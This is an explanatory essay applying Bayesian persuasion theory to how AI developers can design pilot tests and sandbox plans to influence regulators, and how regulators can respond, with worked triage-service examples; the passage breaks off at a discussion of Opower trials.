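# How AI developers can design pilot tests to influence regulators, and how regulators can respond

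## Pilots, regulators and persuasion by choice of test

When a company wants to use an AI system in medicine, finance or another regulated field, a regulator usually has to set the oversight terms, meaning the conditions under which the system may run. The regulator can refuse permission, allow use with a human checking the output, or allow use without that check. Much of the evidence for this decision can come from a pilot, which is a limited early test or trial deployment. The developer, who wants permission to sell the system, often plans and pays for the pilot.

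A developer can report every result truthfully and still bias a regulator's decision through its choice of tests. TORTUS AI, which makes software that writes clinical notes from consultations between doctors and patients, tested a filter for hallucinations, which are passages the language model has made up. In virtual tests, the filter cut the share of affected text from 2.2% to 0.3%, a drop of about 86%. On real-world data, the share fell from 2.9% to 1.3%, a drop of about 55%. The company reported both results in its chapter of the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), published by the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices. A company that had run only the virtual tests could truthfully have reported just the 86% drop. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that controlled testing alone does not reproduce real-world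 performance well enough.

A developer can influence a regulator by picking a test for the decisions it will tend to produce, even if it describes the test openly, runs it once and reports whatever comes out. Economists study this kind of influence under the name Bayesian persuasion. It differs from lying about results, as when a developer sees twelve errors and reports two, and from hiding them, as when it runs five tests and submits only the best. Audits can catch the lie and a public register of tests can expose the hidden results, but neither stops a developer from openly choosing an easy test. The developer controls the design of the pilot, which is everything the parties settle before results come in, including the cases, the population, the metric, the pass mark, the length and the rule for reporting.

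### Bayes' rule and the approval threshold

How far should a result move a regulator? Before the pilot the regulator holds some probability that the system is safe, called the prior. After seeing the result it holds a revised probability, the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds, where a probability of 0.3 becomes odds of 3 to 7:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

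For a given pilot design, the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe.

Suppose a developer wants approval for an AI triage service, which sorts patients by urgency, to work unchecked. The regulator's prior probability that the system is safe is 0.3. A safe system would pass the pilot 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time (the test's false pass rate). A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the posterior odds are 3/7 × 3 = 9/7, a probability of about 0.56. A fail is seven times as probable from an unsafe system (70% against 10%), so it lowers the regulator's probability that the system is safe to about 0.06.

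The pilot's design affects the calculation only through the likelihood ratio. The regulator learns very little from a pass without knowing how often an unsafe system would also pass. If an unsafe system would pass as often as a safe one, the ratio is 1 and the regulator's probability should stay at 0.3, however good the score is.

Whether 0.56 is enough depends on the stakes. Say that approving the triage service gains the regulator 1 if the service is safe and loses 3 if it is unsafe, while refusing gives 0 either way. These are units of whatever the regulator cares about, presumably patients' health for the most part. At a posterior of p, approving is worth

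p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

on average, which reaches zero at p = 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. That is the approval threshold: the lowest posterior at which approving is at least as good for the regulator as refusing. In general it is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so a regulator who feared an unsafe approval nine times as much as it valued a safe one would need 0.9.

Without a pilot, approving is worth −1.8, so the regulator refuses. After a pass on the test above, approving is worth −0.75, so the regulator still refuses. A pass would need a likelihood ratio of at least 7 to raise the odds that the service is safe from 3:7 to the required 3:1. The developer wants approval whether or not the service is safe. This assumption makes the conflict of interest clear, but it is a simplification, because accidents cost real companies money through lawsuits and lost customers.

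A developer cannot design a test that makes a rational regulator more optimistic on average. The triage service passes the test 48% of the time overall and fails 52% of the time. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by those chances, is 0.3, exactly the prior. The same is true of every test design. Within that limit, the developer can still choose how much a good or bad result changes the regulator's belief, and this choice matters a lot.

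### The prosecutor and the judge

The theory comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which asks whether one person, the sender, can gain by choosing what another, the receiver, will learn, even when the receiver is perfectly rational and knows what the sender is doing. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of error equally bad. Both believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report everything he finds.

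If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation settles the matter completely, she convicts 30% of the time. He can get more convictions with a less precise investigation. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, his best investigation points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, and clears the other 40. Half of the 60 defendants who look guilty are guilty, so the judge's posterior probability of guilt for each is exactly 0.5, and she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor prefers, so she convicts all 60, knowing that only 30 are guilty.

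The judge has made no mistake, but the partial investigation doesn't improve her accuracy. She gets 70 of the 100 verdicts right (30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals), the same number she would get by acquitting everyone without an investigation. A full investigation would have let her get all 100 right.

The prosecutor loses nothing when the judge acquits, because she would have acquitted at 0.3 anyway. He can therefore concentrate all the evidence of innocence on 40 defendants, which raises the probability of guilt among the other 60 to 0.5, enough for the judge to convict them. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can gain whenever the receiver would not take the sender's preferred action by default and small changes in her belief around the prior would not change what she does. The triage regulator meets both conditions. It refuses at 0.3 and would also refuse at 0.25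 or 0.35, so the developer can gain from its choice of pilot. The best pilot can be calculated in the same way, with 0.75 in place of 0.5.

The second condition is important, as another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples shows. A lobbyist commissions a study for a politician who can set policy anywhere on a continuous scale, so every small shift in belief shifts the policy a little. The lobbyist does best with either a study that reveals everything or no study, depending on how closely his interests match the public's. A partly informative study is never strictly better. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that this fits poorly with the common finding that industry-funded studies favour the industry. They suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or the real payoffs may differ from those in the example. Oversight terms come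 in a few distinct steps, so a licensing decision is much closer to the courtroom example than to the lobbyist example.

In the standard regulatory example, a drug company replaces the prosecutor and a medicines agency replaces the judge. The company chooses the trial without knowing for sure whether its drug works. Kamenica and Gentzkow single out medical research as an especially clear fit because companies must submit the design of a drug trial to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance, and major medical journals will not consider a randomised trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Departing from the design invalidates the study. Later work has taken the same approach to the stress tests that supervisors run on banks, one of many applications listed in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019). In AI pilots the developer is the sender,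 unlike in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), where the AI system itself chooses what to tell its user.

### Three assumptions, and the pilots that roughly fit

Applying the courtroom result to AI requires three assumptions. The first is that the developer and the regulator share a prior, so neither starts out knowing more about whether the system is safe. The second is that the regulator sees the test design, and the third is that the developer reports the results as agreed. The third requires commitment, meaning that a party binds itself to a design, a reporting rule or a decision rule before anyone knows the results.

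The reporting assumption can be relaxed. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcome stays the same if the developer may withhold findings, provided that the regulator knows which test was run and can verify whatever the developer does report. A regulator that knows a test took place and hears nothing can draw a conclusion from the silence. They also answer the objection that no test can establish for certain that a system is safe, by defining "safe" to mean that the system would do well on the most informative test the developer could run. This is a real concession for AI, because it leaves out any failure that no available test would reveal. Finally, they show that their model gives an upper limit on what a developer can gain from communicating when it cannot commit at all.

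The assumption of a shared prior is harder to defend. Kamenica points out that a school can know every student's ability and still fit the model, as long as its grading policy is public and it has enough students that the overall distribution of ability is publicly known. A developer with a single system is not in that position. If the developer has already run the test privately, it knows how the pilot will go before proposing it, so the regulator should treat the proposal itself as evidence of what the developer knows.

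Among existing AI pilots, regulatory sandboxes probably come closest to meeting the assumptions. In a sandbox, a company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with temporary relief from particular rules. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016, for financial products, and more than 70 jurisdictions had followed by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025). American states have tried related arrangements, such as Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes a written protocol in its definition of a sandbox, under which testing takes place "pursuant to a sandbox plan for a limited time under regulatory supervision" (quoted in the European Parliament Think Tank's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, 2026).

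The European Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487 (2026) set out the detailed EU rules in November 2026. Each member state should have at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2027, and a company should agree to the terms before it enters. An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), listed the minimum contents of the sandbox plan, including an end date, the objectives, the scope of the activities and a plan for any real-world testing. Under the draft, neither side could change the plan without the other's consent. This roughly amounts to commitment to a visible design, but the minimum list has no metric or pass mark, so a company and an authority could agree a plan that included every item and still leave open what would count as success.

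A regulator can supervise a test without writing it. In the process that Buscemi and colleagues lay out for the EU, the company proposes the testing scope in the plan it submits, sets the objectives with technical experts, and may run the tests itself under their guidance. The AI Airlock, the MHRA's sandbox for medical AI, has worked in much the same way. In its second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, the agency selected seven candidates from 51 applications. According to the NHS's *Building on the spirit of exploration*, the Airlock team and each manufacturer developed the test plan together, including the questions, methods and evidence collection. The companies then carried out all the virtual and real-world testing and all the analysis. For the earlier pilot phase, the terms in the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* required companies to pay for their own studies and find their own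 data.

The regulator in the Airlock sees the test's design and helps to shape it, while the developer keeps considerable influence over what the test will find. The assumption that they share a prior is more doubtful. TORTUS AI's product was already in use across British healthcare when the company joined, and it brought questions from that experience, so it very likely knew more than the agency did about how the software behaved.

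A sandbox does not end in a licence. The Airlock exists mainly so that the regulator can learn where its rules fall short, and under the EU regulation leaving a sandbox does not count as approval. But the bodies that later assess the product under that regulation must "positively take into account" the sandbox's exit report, with a view to speeding up their assessment. A developer who cares about the later decision therefore has good reason to care about the sandbox plan.

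## The developer's best pilot when the regulator can see the design

Suppose the developer of the triage service may propose any pilot, as long as the regulator sees the whole design beforehand and the true result afterwards. Kamenica breaks the standard model into steps. Here, the developer first chooses a design, and the regulator reads it. The service is either safe or unsafe, and neither side knows which. The pilot then produces a result, whose probability depends on the design and on whether the service is safe. The regulator updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule and chooses the oversight terms. Only the developer's choice is strategic, because the regulator does what is best given its posterior.

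The developer gets a payoff of 1 if the regulator approves the service and 0 if it refuses, so the developer wants the pilot design most likely to get the service approved.

### Choosing posteriors instead of tests

There are too many possible tests to search one by one, so we describe each design by the posteriors it can lead to and how often it leads to each. For example, the earlier test with a 30% false pass rate leads to a posterior of 0.56 with probability 0.48 and a posterior of 0.06 with probability 0.52. The posteriors must average to the prior, a rule economists call Bayes plausibility.

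Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the reverse also holds: for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, there is some test that would produce it. The developer can therefore choose the posteriors first and work out the test later. If D(p) is the developer's payoff when the regulator's posterior is p, the problem is

maximise the average of D(p), subject to the average of p being 0.3

For the triage service, D(p) is 0 when p is below 0.75 and 1 when p is 0.75 or more, assuming again that an indifferent regulator approves.

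The regulator approves only when the posterior is at least 0.75. If it approved more than 40% of the time, the average posterior would exceed 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, even if the posterior were zero in all the other cases. The average posterior must equal the prior, which is 0.3, so no honest pilot can win approval more than 40% of the time. The developer reaches 40% only if the posterior is exactly 0.75 whenever the regulator approves and 0 whenever it refuses.

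Other problems have less obvious answers, and for those there is a method that works by drawing. Plot D(p) against p. A design with two possible results picks out two points on the graph, and the developer's expected payoff is the height of the straight line between them, measured at the prior. The best payoffs available at each prior form a new curve, the concave closure of D. It is the lowest curve that never drops below D and never bends upwards:

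C(p) = the largest average of D over all sets of posteriors that average to p

For the triage service, the closure is a straight line from 0 up to the threshold and flat after that:

C(p) = p / 0.75 for p up to 0.75, and C(p) = 1 above it

At the prior, C(0.3) = 0.4 while D(0.3) = 0, so the right to choose the pilot is worth 0.4 to the developer. A pilot helps the developer exactly when C lies above D at the prior.

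The method is older than the theory of persuasion. Kamenica traces it to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who worked on it in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The worry was that American negotiating tactics might reveal the nature of the country's arsenal.

### The pilot that wins approval 40% of the time

Bayes' rule turns the chosen posteriors back into a test:

chance that a safe system passes = 0.4 × 0.75 / 0.3 = 1

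chance that an unsafe system passes = 0.4 × 0.25 / 0.7 = 1/7

Of 100 services like this one, 30 would be safe. All 30 would pass, along with 10 of the 70 unsafe ones, and the regulator would approve all 40, a quarter of them unsafe. A perfect test would lead to 30 approvals, so the extra ten percentage points in the developer's chance of approval come entirely from unsafe services.

This pilot is quite demanding, since six out of seven unsafe systems fail it. The easier test with a 30% false pass rate would never win approval. Even a self-interested developer wants a fairly tough test when facing a sceptical regulator, though no tougher than it needs, so the regulator should not take such a test as a sign that the developer has put the public interest first.

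A failed pilot proves that the service is unsafe. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that, under the sender's best design, the receiver takes the sender's least preferred action only when certain that it is right. The regulator therefore never refuses a safe service, and all its mistakes are approvals of unsafe ones. The developer also has no reason to run another test afterwards, because no further result could get a failed service approved and a service that passed already has approval.

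Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, with two possible oversight terms, a detailed score would serve the developer no better than a pass or fail. If scores of 81 and 94 both lead to approval, the developer can merge them into one result without changing any decision.

People seem to follow this logic to some extent. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) ran persuasion games in the laboratory, varying how far senders could commit to a communication strategy and whether receivers could verify messages. The results broadly supported the theory's account of why commitment matters.

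### Why the regulator gains nothing

The regulator gains 30 from the 30 safe approvals and loses 10 × 3 = 30 from the 10 unsafe ones, so its expected gain from the pilot is zero. With a perfect test, it would have approved only the 30 safe services, for an average gain of 0.3 per service.

Like the judge, the regulator isn't deceived, and its posterior of 0.75 after a pass is correct. But evidence helps a decision-maker only if it leads to a better decision than she would have made without it. Without the pilot, the regulator would have refused, for a payoff of 0. After a fail it still refuses, and after a pass, approval has an expected payoff of 4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0, the same as refusal. The pilot therefore doesn't raise the regulator's expected payoff.

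The developer captures all the value of the information because it weakens the test until the regulator is barely willing to approve. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same result in a model of product trials. The seller's best trial splits customers into those who are sure the product is not for them and those barely willing to buy, and the buyers get no surplus.

A more cautious regulator gets a harder test but no gain. If an unsafe approval cost it 9 instead of 3, its threshold would be 0.9, and the developer would cut the false pass rate from 1 in 7 to 1 in 21. Approval would come a third of the time, and one approved service in ten would be unsafe. By the regulator's own reckoning, that one bad approval would again cancel the nine good ones. (A regulator that announces a bar above its true threshold is in a better position, since its approvals are then worth more than zero.)

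The developer's best pilot also depends on the prior. The table keeps the approval threshold at 0.75.

| Prior that the service is safe | Chance of approval | False pass rate | Regulator's payoff | Regulator's payoff with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 4% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 14% | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 93% | 78% | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

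The better a service's reputation, the easier the test its developer will choose. When the prior is above 0.75, the regulator would approve without a pilot, so a pilot could change the decision only to a rejection. The developer therefore prefers a pilot that every system passes, or at least one whose worst result leaves the posterior above 0.75. The regulator may still have a lot to learn from an informative pilot. With a prior of 0.8, it gets 0.2 from approving everything but would get 0.8 with a perfect test.

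The regulator's gain is exactly zero only if the developer hits the threshold precisely. A developer that wanted some margin for error might aim for a posterior of 0.8. The regulator would then approve 37.5% of the time and gain 0.075. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a receiver who has to judge the sender's credibility from a limited sample of data. A small amount of uncertainty leads the sender to provide more information than in the standard model, which makes the receiver strictly better off. By the same logic, a developer may choose a stricter test if the regulator can only estimate the test's false pass rate.

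In *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024), the sender has private information, so the receiver updates her beliefs when she sees which experiment the sender has chosen, and again when she sees the outcome. A developer with private doubts about its service would likewise have to consider what its choice of pilot reveals.

Liability for accidents improves the developer's pilot only if it is large enough. Suppose that approval is worth 1 to the developer, minus d in lawsuits and lost customers if the service is unsafe. If d is below 1, the developer still wants approval for every service, so its best pilot stays the same. Doubling d from 0.4 to 0.8, for example, would not improve the pilot. If d is above 1, the developer wants approval only for safe services and would choose a perfect test.

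### When the regulator can allow checked use

Regulators often have a middle option of allowing the system only if a human checks its output. Suppose the regulator allows checked use once its posterior reaches 0.5 and unchecked use once it reaches 0.75. Checked use is worth 1 to the developer, and unchecked use is worth v, which is more than 1 because customers don't have to pay for checkers.

These thresholds require slightly different stakes from before. With checked use, the regulator now gains 0.5 if the service is safe and loses 0.5 if it is not. With unchecked use, it gains 1 if the service is safe and loses 2 if it is not. The two options are then equally good when the regulator's posterior probability that the service is safe is 0.75. If the loss from unchecked use were still 3, the regulator would want a posterior above 0.75 before it gave up the human check.

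The developer now has two sensible targets. If it aims for a posterior of 0.5, all the safe services and 3 in 7 of the unsafe ones pass. It wins checked use 60% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.6. If it aims for 0.75, it returns to the test that 1 in 7 unsafe services pass and wins unchecked use 40% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.4v. The harder test is better for the developer when v is above 1.5. On the graph of D(p), the developer picks the step with the steeper line from the origin.

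So the menu of oversight terms affects which test the developer chooses, sometimes for the worse. Suppose v is 2 because human checkers are expensive, and a government subsidises them until v falls to 1.3. The subsidy makes checked use more attractive, which may have been the aim, but it also leads the developer to switch to the easier test, raising the false pass rate from 14% to 43%.

The regulator gains from the pilot if the developer aims for unchecked use, but gains nothing if the developer aims for a posterior of 0.5. At a posterior of 0.75, both kinds of use are worth 0.25 to the regulator, so a pilot that reaches this posterior 40% of the time is worth 0.1. If checked use were not available, the regulator would compare unchecked use only with refusal and would accept it from a posterior of two-thirds. The developer would then aim for two-thirds, and the regulator would gain nothing.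 The regulator therefore benefits from having the option of checked use, even though it never uses it when the developer aims for unchecked use.

For a service with a better reputation, the developer's best pilot may have no result that leads to refusal. Suppose the prior is 0.6 and v is 1.2. The regulator would allow checked use without any pilot, and the developer doesn't want to risk losing that. Its best design gives a good result to half of the safe services and a quarter of the unsafe ones. A good result raises the posterior to 0.75, and the regulator allows unchecked use. A bad result lowers it to 0.5, which is still enough for checked use. The pilot might look like a serious safety test even though neither result would lead the regulator to refuse the service.

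### When the developer cannot tune the test

No developer can set a false pass rate to exactly one in seven, because real pilots depend on actual patients, existing benchmarks and available staff. Kamenica and Gentzkow answer this kind of objection by defining "safe" as doing well on the best available test. This deals only with a limit on how good tests can be, and the developer can still weaken the best test by any amount. *Experimental Persuasion* (Ball and Espín-Sánchez, 2021) instead restricts the developer to a fixed list of feasible experiments, and treats the standard model as the special case in which the list includes every experiment.

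The regulator benefits when the developer has few tests to choose from. Suppose the developer has only three options. Safe systems always pass all three, while unsafe systems pass 30%, 10% and 2% of the time. The developer picks the 10% test, because a pass on the 30% test wouldn't convince the regulator to approve the system. The regulator then approves 37% of the time and gains 0.09. Without the 10% test, the developer would have to use the 2% test, and the regulator's gain would rise to about 0.26.

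The regulator may not know which tests the developer can run, though. Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, study a sender who alone knows which experiments are feasible and can hide some of them. One of their examples is firms that propose tests to regulators. Suppose every developer can run a test with a false pass rate of 1 in 14, and some can also run a perfect test. The weaker test leads to approval 35% of the time and the perfect one 30%, so a developer that can run both will hide the perfect one.

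In Gan and Li's model, the regulator can commit to a decision rule in advance. Its best rule either treats each developer as it would if it knew which tests that developer could run, or gives a whole range of developers the same expected reward. In this example, the regulator could approve a random six in seven of the services that pass the weaker test. That lowers the chance of approval to 30%, so developers no longer gain by hiding the perfect test. With these numbers, the random rejections are worth making if at least one developer in eight has the perfect test.

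A developer with only crude tests may also be able to combine them, a possibility that *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* (2023) considers in general form. Go back to the test that 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones pass. One pass is not enough for approval. But suppose the developer runs the test seven times on fresh cases and counts four passes as success. If the errors in each run are independent, 99.7% of safe systems and 12.6% of unsafe ones succeed. The posterior after a success is 0.77, and approval comes 38.7% of the time, very close to the 40% maximum. The regulator gains only about 0.03. (In *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (2021), the sender designs only some phases of a trial and has to take the others as given.)

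The assumption that errors are independent matters a lot here. If an unsafe triage service passes because none of the test cases involves a child, more runs without children will not expose it. But the developer can also use gaps in coverage to adjust the test. If each unsafe service had one of seven equally common faults, a test that reliably caught six of them would have a false pass rate of exactly one in seven.

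Ichihashi (2019), in *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion*, shows that in the basic case a regulator gains nothing by limiting how precise the developer's tests may be. In his model, a designer sets the most informative test that the sender (here, the developer) may run, and the sender can run that test or any less informative version of it. If there are two possible actions and the sender always prefers the same one, the receiver (the regulator) gets the same payoff as with no information, whatever the limit. This is because, as before, if a pass on the permitted test were strong enough evidence to give the regulator a real gain, the developer would make the test less informative until a few more unsafe services passed.

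Limits can help if the developer shares some of the regulator's fears. One of Ichihashi's examples has three equally likely states, which for the triage service could be safe, flawed but profitable, and so dangerous that even the developer would lose by selling it. Approval is worth 1, −1 and −1 to the regulator in these states, and 1, 1 and −1 to the developer. If the developer could choose any test, it would run one that both safe and flawed services pass, and the regulator would gain nothing. If the regulator permits only a test of whether the service is safe, the developer can't pass flawed services without passing just as many dangerous ones, so it has no reason to make the test less accurate. The regulator then gains an average of 1/3, as much as it would from a perfect test.

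Limits can also help if the developer does not know the regulator's threshold, though this uncertainty can help the regulator even without limits. Suppose the developer thinks the threshold is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9. Aiming for 0.6 wins approval 25% of the time, because half the time the threshold is 0.9 and the regulator rejects. Aiming for 0.9 wins approval 33% of the time, so the developer chooses the harder test. If the threshold is actually 0.6, the regulator gets much better evidence than it needed.

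*Delegated Information Provision* (Bilotta, Carnehl and Preusser, 2026) studies limits in a setting of this kind, where quality varies along a scale and the decision-maker's threshold is private. Without limits, the experimenter reveals the exact quality of weak cases and groups everything above some cut-off into a single top category. Bilotta and colleagues find that the best limit forces some middling cases into a category of their own. The experimenter can then put fewer borderline cases in the top category, so it shrinks. A little blurring near the cut-off barely harms the decision-maker, while better information about the strongest cases helps much more. Under their main assumptions, some limit of this kind always beats giving the experimenter a free choice. If the threshold is fixed and known, limits do not help, which agrees with Ichihashi's result. A regulator that publishes a precise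 threshold should therefore not expect much from restricting test methods in this way, as long as the developer can still blur the results.

Sometimes a developer controls only the size of the pilot. Kamenica mentions an early model by Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo in which the sender chooses how many times to repeat a fixed test. Patil and Salant (2024) study the same kind of problem in *Optimal sample sizes and statistical decision rules*. Each case in the pilot succeeds with a probability equal to the system's true success rate, and the regulator sees every outcome. Better systems therefore tend to produce better results, and the developer can't design a test on which a service that is right 55% of the time looks the same as one that is right 95% of the time.

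Patil and Salant first consider a decision-maker who ignores prior beliefs and takes the sample's success rate at face value. If she requires a success rate of at least 55%, and the developer's prior moderately favours high success rates, the developer's best sample is nine cases, of which at least five must succeed. If she requires 75%, the best sample is a single case. A triage service that is right 60% of the time would have a 60% chance of approval with that single case. In a pilot with 100 patients, its chance of getting at least 75 right would be well under 1%.

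A regulator that uses Bayes' rule is harder to exploit, but the developer still prefers a small pilot. Suppose that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and that the regulator approves the service if its expected success rate after the pilot is at least 0.75. With unlimited data, the regulator would approve 25% of the time. By Patil and Salant's formula, the developer's best pilot has two patients. The regulator approves if the service gets both right, which happens a third of the time. A developer that could design any test would win approval half of the time, by using a test that passes every service with a success rate above 0.5 and fails the rest.

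Controlling only the sample size thus gives the developer a third of the advantage that full control would. This limit on the developer's control doesn't help the regulator in this example. After two correct answers the expected success rate is exactly 0.75, so approval is again worth no more to the regulator than refusal. If the threshold were 0.70, pilots with two, five or eight patients would all give the developer the same one-in-three chance of approval. The regulator would gain from each of them, and twice as much from eight patients as from two.

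## Choosing the pilot population

The regulator learns more from a larger pilot only if some of the extra patients could expose a fault. Suppose the developer tests the triage service on 250 patients and it makes no serious errors. A safe service makes a serious error in 0.2% of cases. An unsafe one has the same error rate with most patients but makes a serious error in 2% of hard cases, such as patients with several illnesses or with symptoms they struggle to describe.

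With an easy case, a safe and an unsafe service are equally likely to avoid a serious error, so a good result has a likelihood ratio of 1. With a hard case, the chances are 99.8% and 98%. If errors are independent, the ratios multiply, and the clean record as a whole has

likelihood ratio = (0.998 / 0.98)^(number of hard cases)

The number of easy cases does not appear in the formula. The table starts from the usual prior of 0.3.

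| Hard cases among the 250 | Chance that an unsafe service has a clean record | Likelihood ratio | Posterior after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 1 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 38% | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| 107 | 9% | 7 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4% | 15 | 0.87 |
| 250 | 0.6% | 95 | 0.98 |

In all five pilots, the developer could truthfully report 250 patients and no serious errors. The regulator should still refuse approval if the pilot included 25 hard cases, because it takes about 107 hard cases to reach the approval threshold of 0.75.

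The regulator learns more per patient from a pilot that deliberately includes a larger share of hard cases than the patient population does. A representative sample contains too few. If one patient in ten is a hard case, a random sample of 250 will contain about 25 hard cases, and the developer would need a random sample of about 1,070 to get 107.

If the regulator can see the mix, the developer again aims to just reach the threshold, so it includes 107 hard cases. It wins approval about 32% of the time (assuming the regulator rightly ignores errors on easy cases), compared with about 26% for 150 hard cases. The regulator gains almost nothing from the pilot with 107 hard cases and about 0.12 from the one with 150.

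If the regulator can't see the mix of cases, the developer does best by including no hard ones. A regulator that expects this should stay at 0.3, however many patients the developer reports.

### Choosing where to run the pilot

Developers often know more than regulators about where their systems work well. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) uses a small model to study what happens when a researcher exploits this kind of knowledge and the evaluator expects it. In each of two cities, a treatment either adds 1 to a patient's health or does nothing, with equal probability. Without treatment, a person's health is 0 or 1, also with equal probability. The researcher treats one person and reports the outcome, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The researcher always wants the treatment accepted, but the evaluator wants to accept it only if its average effect across both cities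 exceeds some threshold.

Suppose the cost is 0.7. If the researcher picks the city and the person at random, a result of 2 occurs 25% of the time. That result proves that the treatment works in that city and leaves a 50% chance that it works in the other. The expected average effect is then 0.75, which exceeds the cost, so the evaluator accepts.

Now suppose the researcher samples selectively. The researcher secretly learns whether the treatment works in one of the cities, then runs the trial there if it does and in the other city if it doesn't. A result of 2 now comes up 37.5% of the time, but it is weaker evidence about the city without the trial. The expected average effect after a 2 is 0.67, so the evaluator never accepts. Both sides are worse off, which Di Tillio and colleagues call a credibility crisis. The researcher would like to promise to choose the city at random, but would be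 tempted to break the promise once the evaluator believed it.

In selective assignment, the researcher knows nothing about the cities but learns one person's untreated health. The researcher treats that person if they are healthy and somebody else if they are not. A result of 2 again occurs 37.5% of the time, but nobody can reach 2 unless the treatment works, so the expected effect after a 2 is still 0.75. The evaluator gets equally good evidence more often, and its expected gain rises by half.

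These results hold for a demanding evaluator and reverse for a lenient one, which refuses only after a bad result. Selective sampling helps a lenient evaluator because a result of 0 in the city the researcher picked shows that the treatment fails in both cities.

A developer that pilots its triage service in the hospitals where the service works best is doing selective sampling. If the pilot compares the service with nurses and the developer steers healthier patients to the service, that is selective assignment. The triage regulator is demanding, since it starts at 0.3 and needs 0.75, so the model suggests that the regulator should worry more about how hospitals are chosen than about how patients are assigned.

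But the good news about selective assignment depends on an outcome that only a working treatment can produce, and on an evaluator who knows exactly how the researcher cheats. In real trials, investigators have held sealed envelopes up to the light to find out which treatment the next patient would get. Di Tillio and colleagues cite work by Kenneth Schulz and others, who found that trials with poor concealment reported treatment effects about 40% larger than properly randomised ones, so a reader who took those results at face value would overestimate the treatments' effects.

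### When a hand-picked sample is informative

A developer can also pick individual cases where it expects good results. This makes the results look better, but a regulator that anticipates the selection can discount them. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, ask whether an evaluator that does so learns more or less from the selected cases than from the same number of random ones.

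In the main version of the model, each result equals the system's true quality plus some noise, or luck. The developer sees a batch of results and reports the best. The evaluator knows the size of the batch, so it can subtract the amount of luck that the best result usually contains. Picking the best result then helps the evaluator if the luck in it varies less from batch to batch than the luck in a random result.

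Whether a larger batch helps or harms the evaluator depends on how quickly high values of the noise become rare. Let F(x) be the probability that the noise is below x. When the developer reports one result, a larger batch always helps the evaluator if the logarithm of −log F(x) is a concave function of x, and always harms it if that function is convex. The boundary between the two cases is the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, for which choosing from a larger batch shifts the best result upwards without changing its spread. Selection helps when the noise has a thinner upper tail than the Gumbel and harms when the tail is thicker. When the developer reports several results, Di Tillio and colleagues use a somewhat stronger condition of the same kind.

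Normal noise, the bell curve, is the favourable case because its upper tail thins out faster and faster. Luck of more than three standard deviations is about 17 times as rare as luck of more than two, and luck of more than four is about 43 times as rare again. The best results of different batches therefore tend to be close together. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, luck adds 1.54 on average to the best of ten random draws, with a standard deviation of only 0.59. After subtracting 1.54, the evaluator has a more precise measure of quality than a single random draw would give. As the batch grows without limit, the evaluator's estimate converges on the true quality.

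With exponential noise, each equal step up in the result is rarer by the same factor, so the best results don't bunch together. If a single result has a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten has a standard deviation of about 1.24, so the evaluator would have been better off with a result picked at random.

A regulator shouldn't take much comfort from the case of normal noise. The regulator has to know roughly how many results the developer chose from, and Di Tillio and colleagues find that substantial uncertainty about this tends to hurt the evaluator. Both papers mostly assume that the evaluator allows for selection correctly, an assumption economists have also tested in the laboratory. An evaluator who doesn't suspect any selection will accept almost everything as the batch grows. The evaluator is also worse off, even with normal noise, if the developer drops every result below a fixed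 standard instead of picking the best from a batch.

The normal case also fits graded scores, such as a hospital's average accuracy, much better than it fits rare errors. Suppose the developer has privately run the triage service on 500 hard cases and may submit any 250 of them. Even an unsafe service would make only about ten serious errors in the 500, so the developer could almost always submit a set with no serious errors. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and knowing the size of the batch wouldn't help the regulator.

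### How much site selection matters in practice

The best measurement comes from an energy-saving programme run by Opower, an American company. Opower works with electricity suppliers to send households letters that compare their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) covers 111 randomised trials of the letters, involving 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten to predict the average saving in the next 101.

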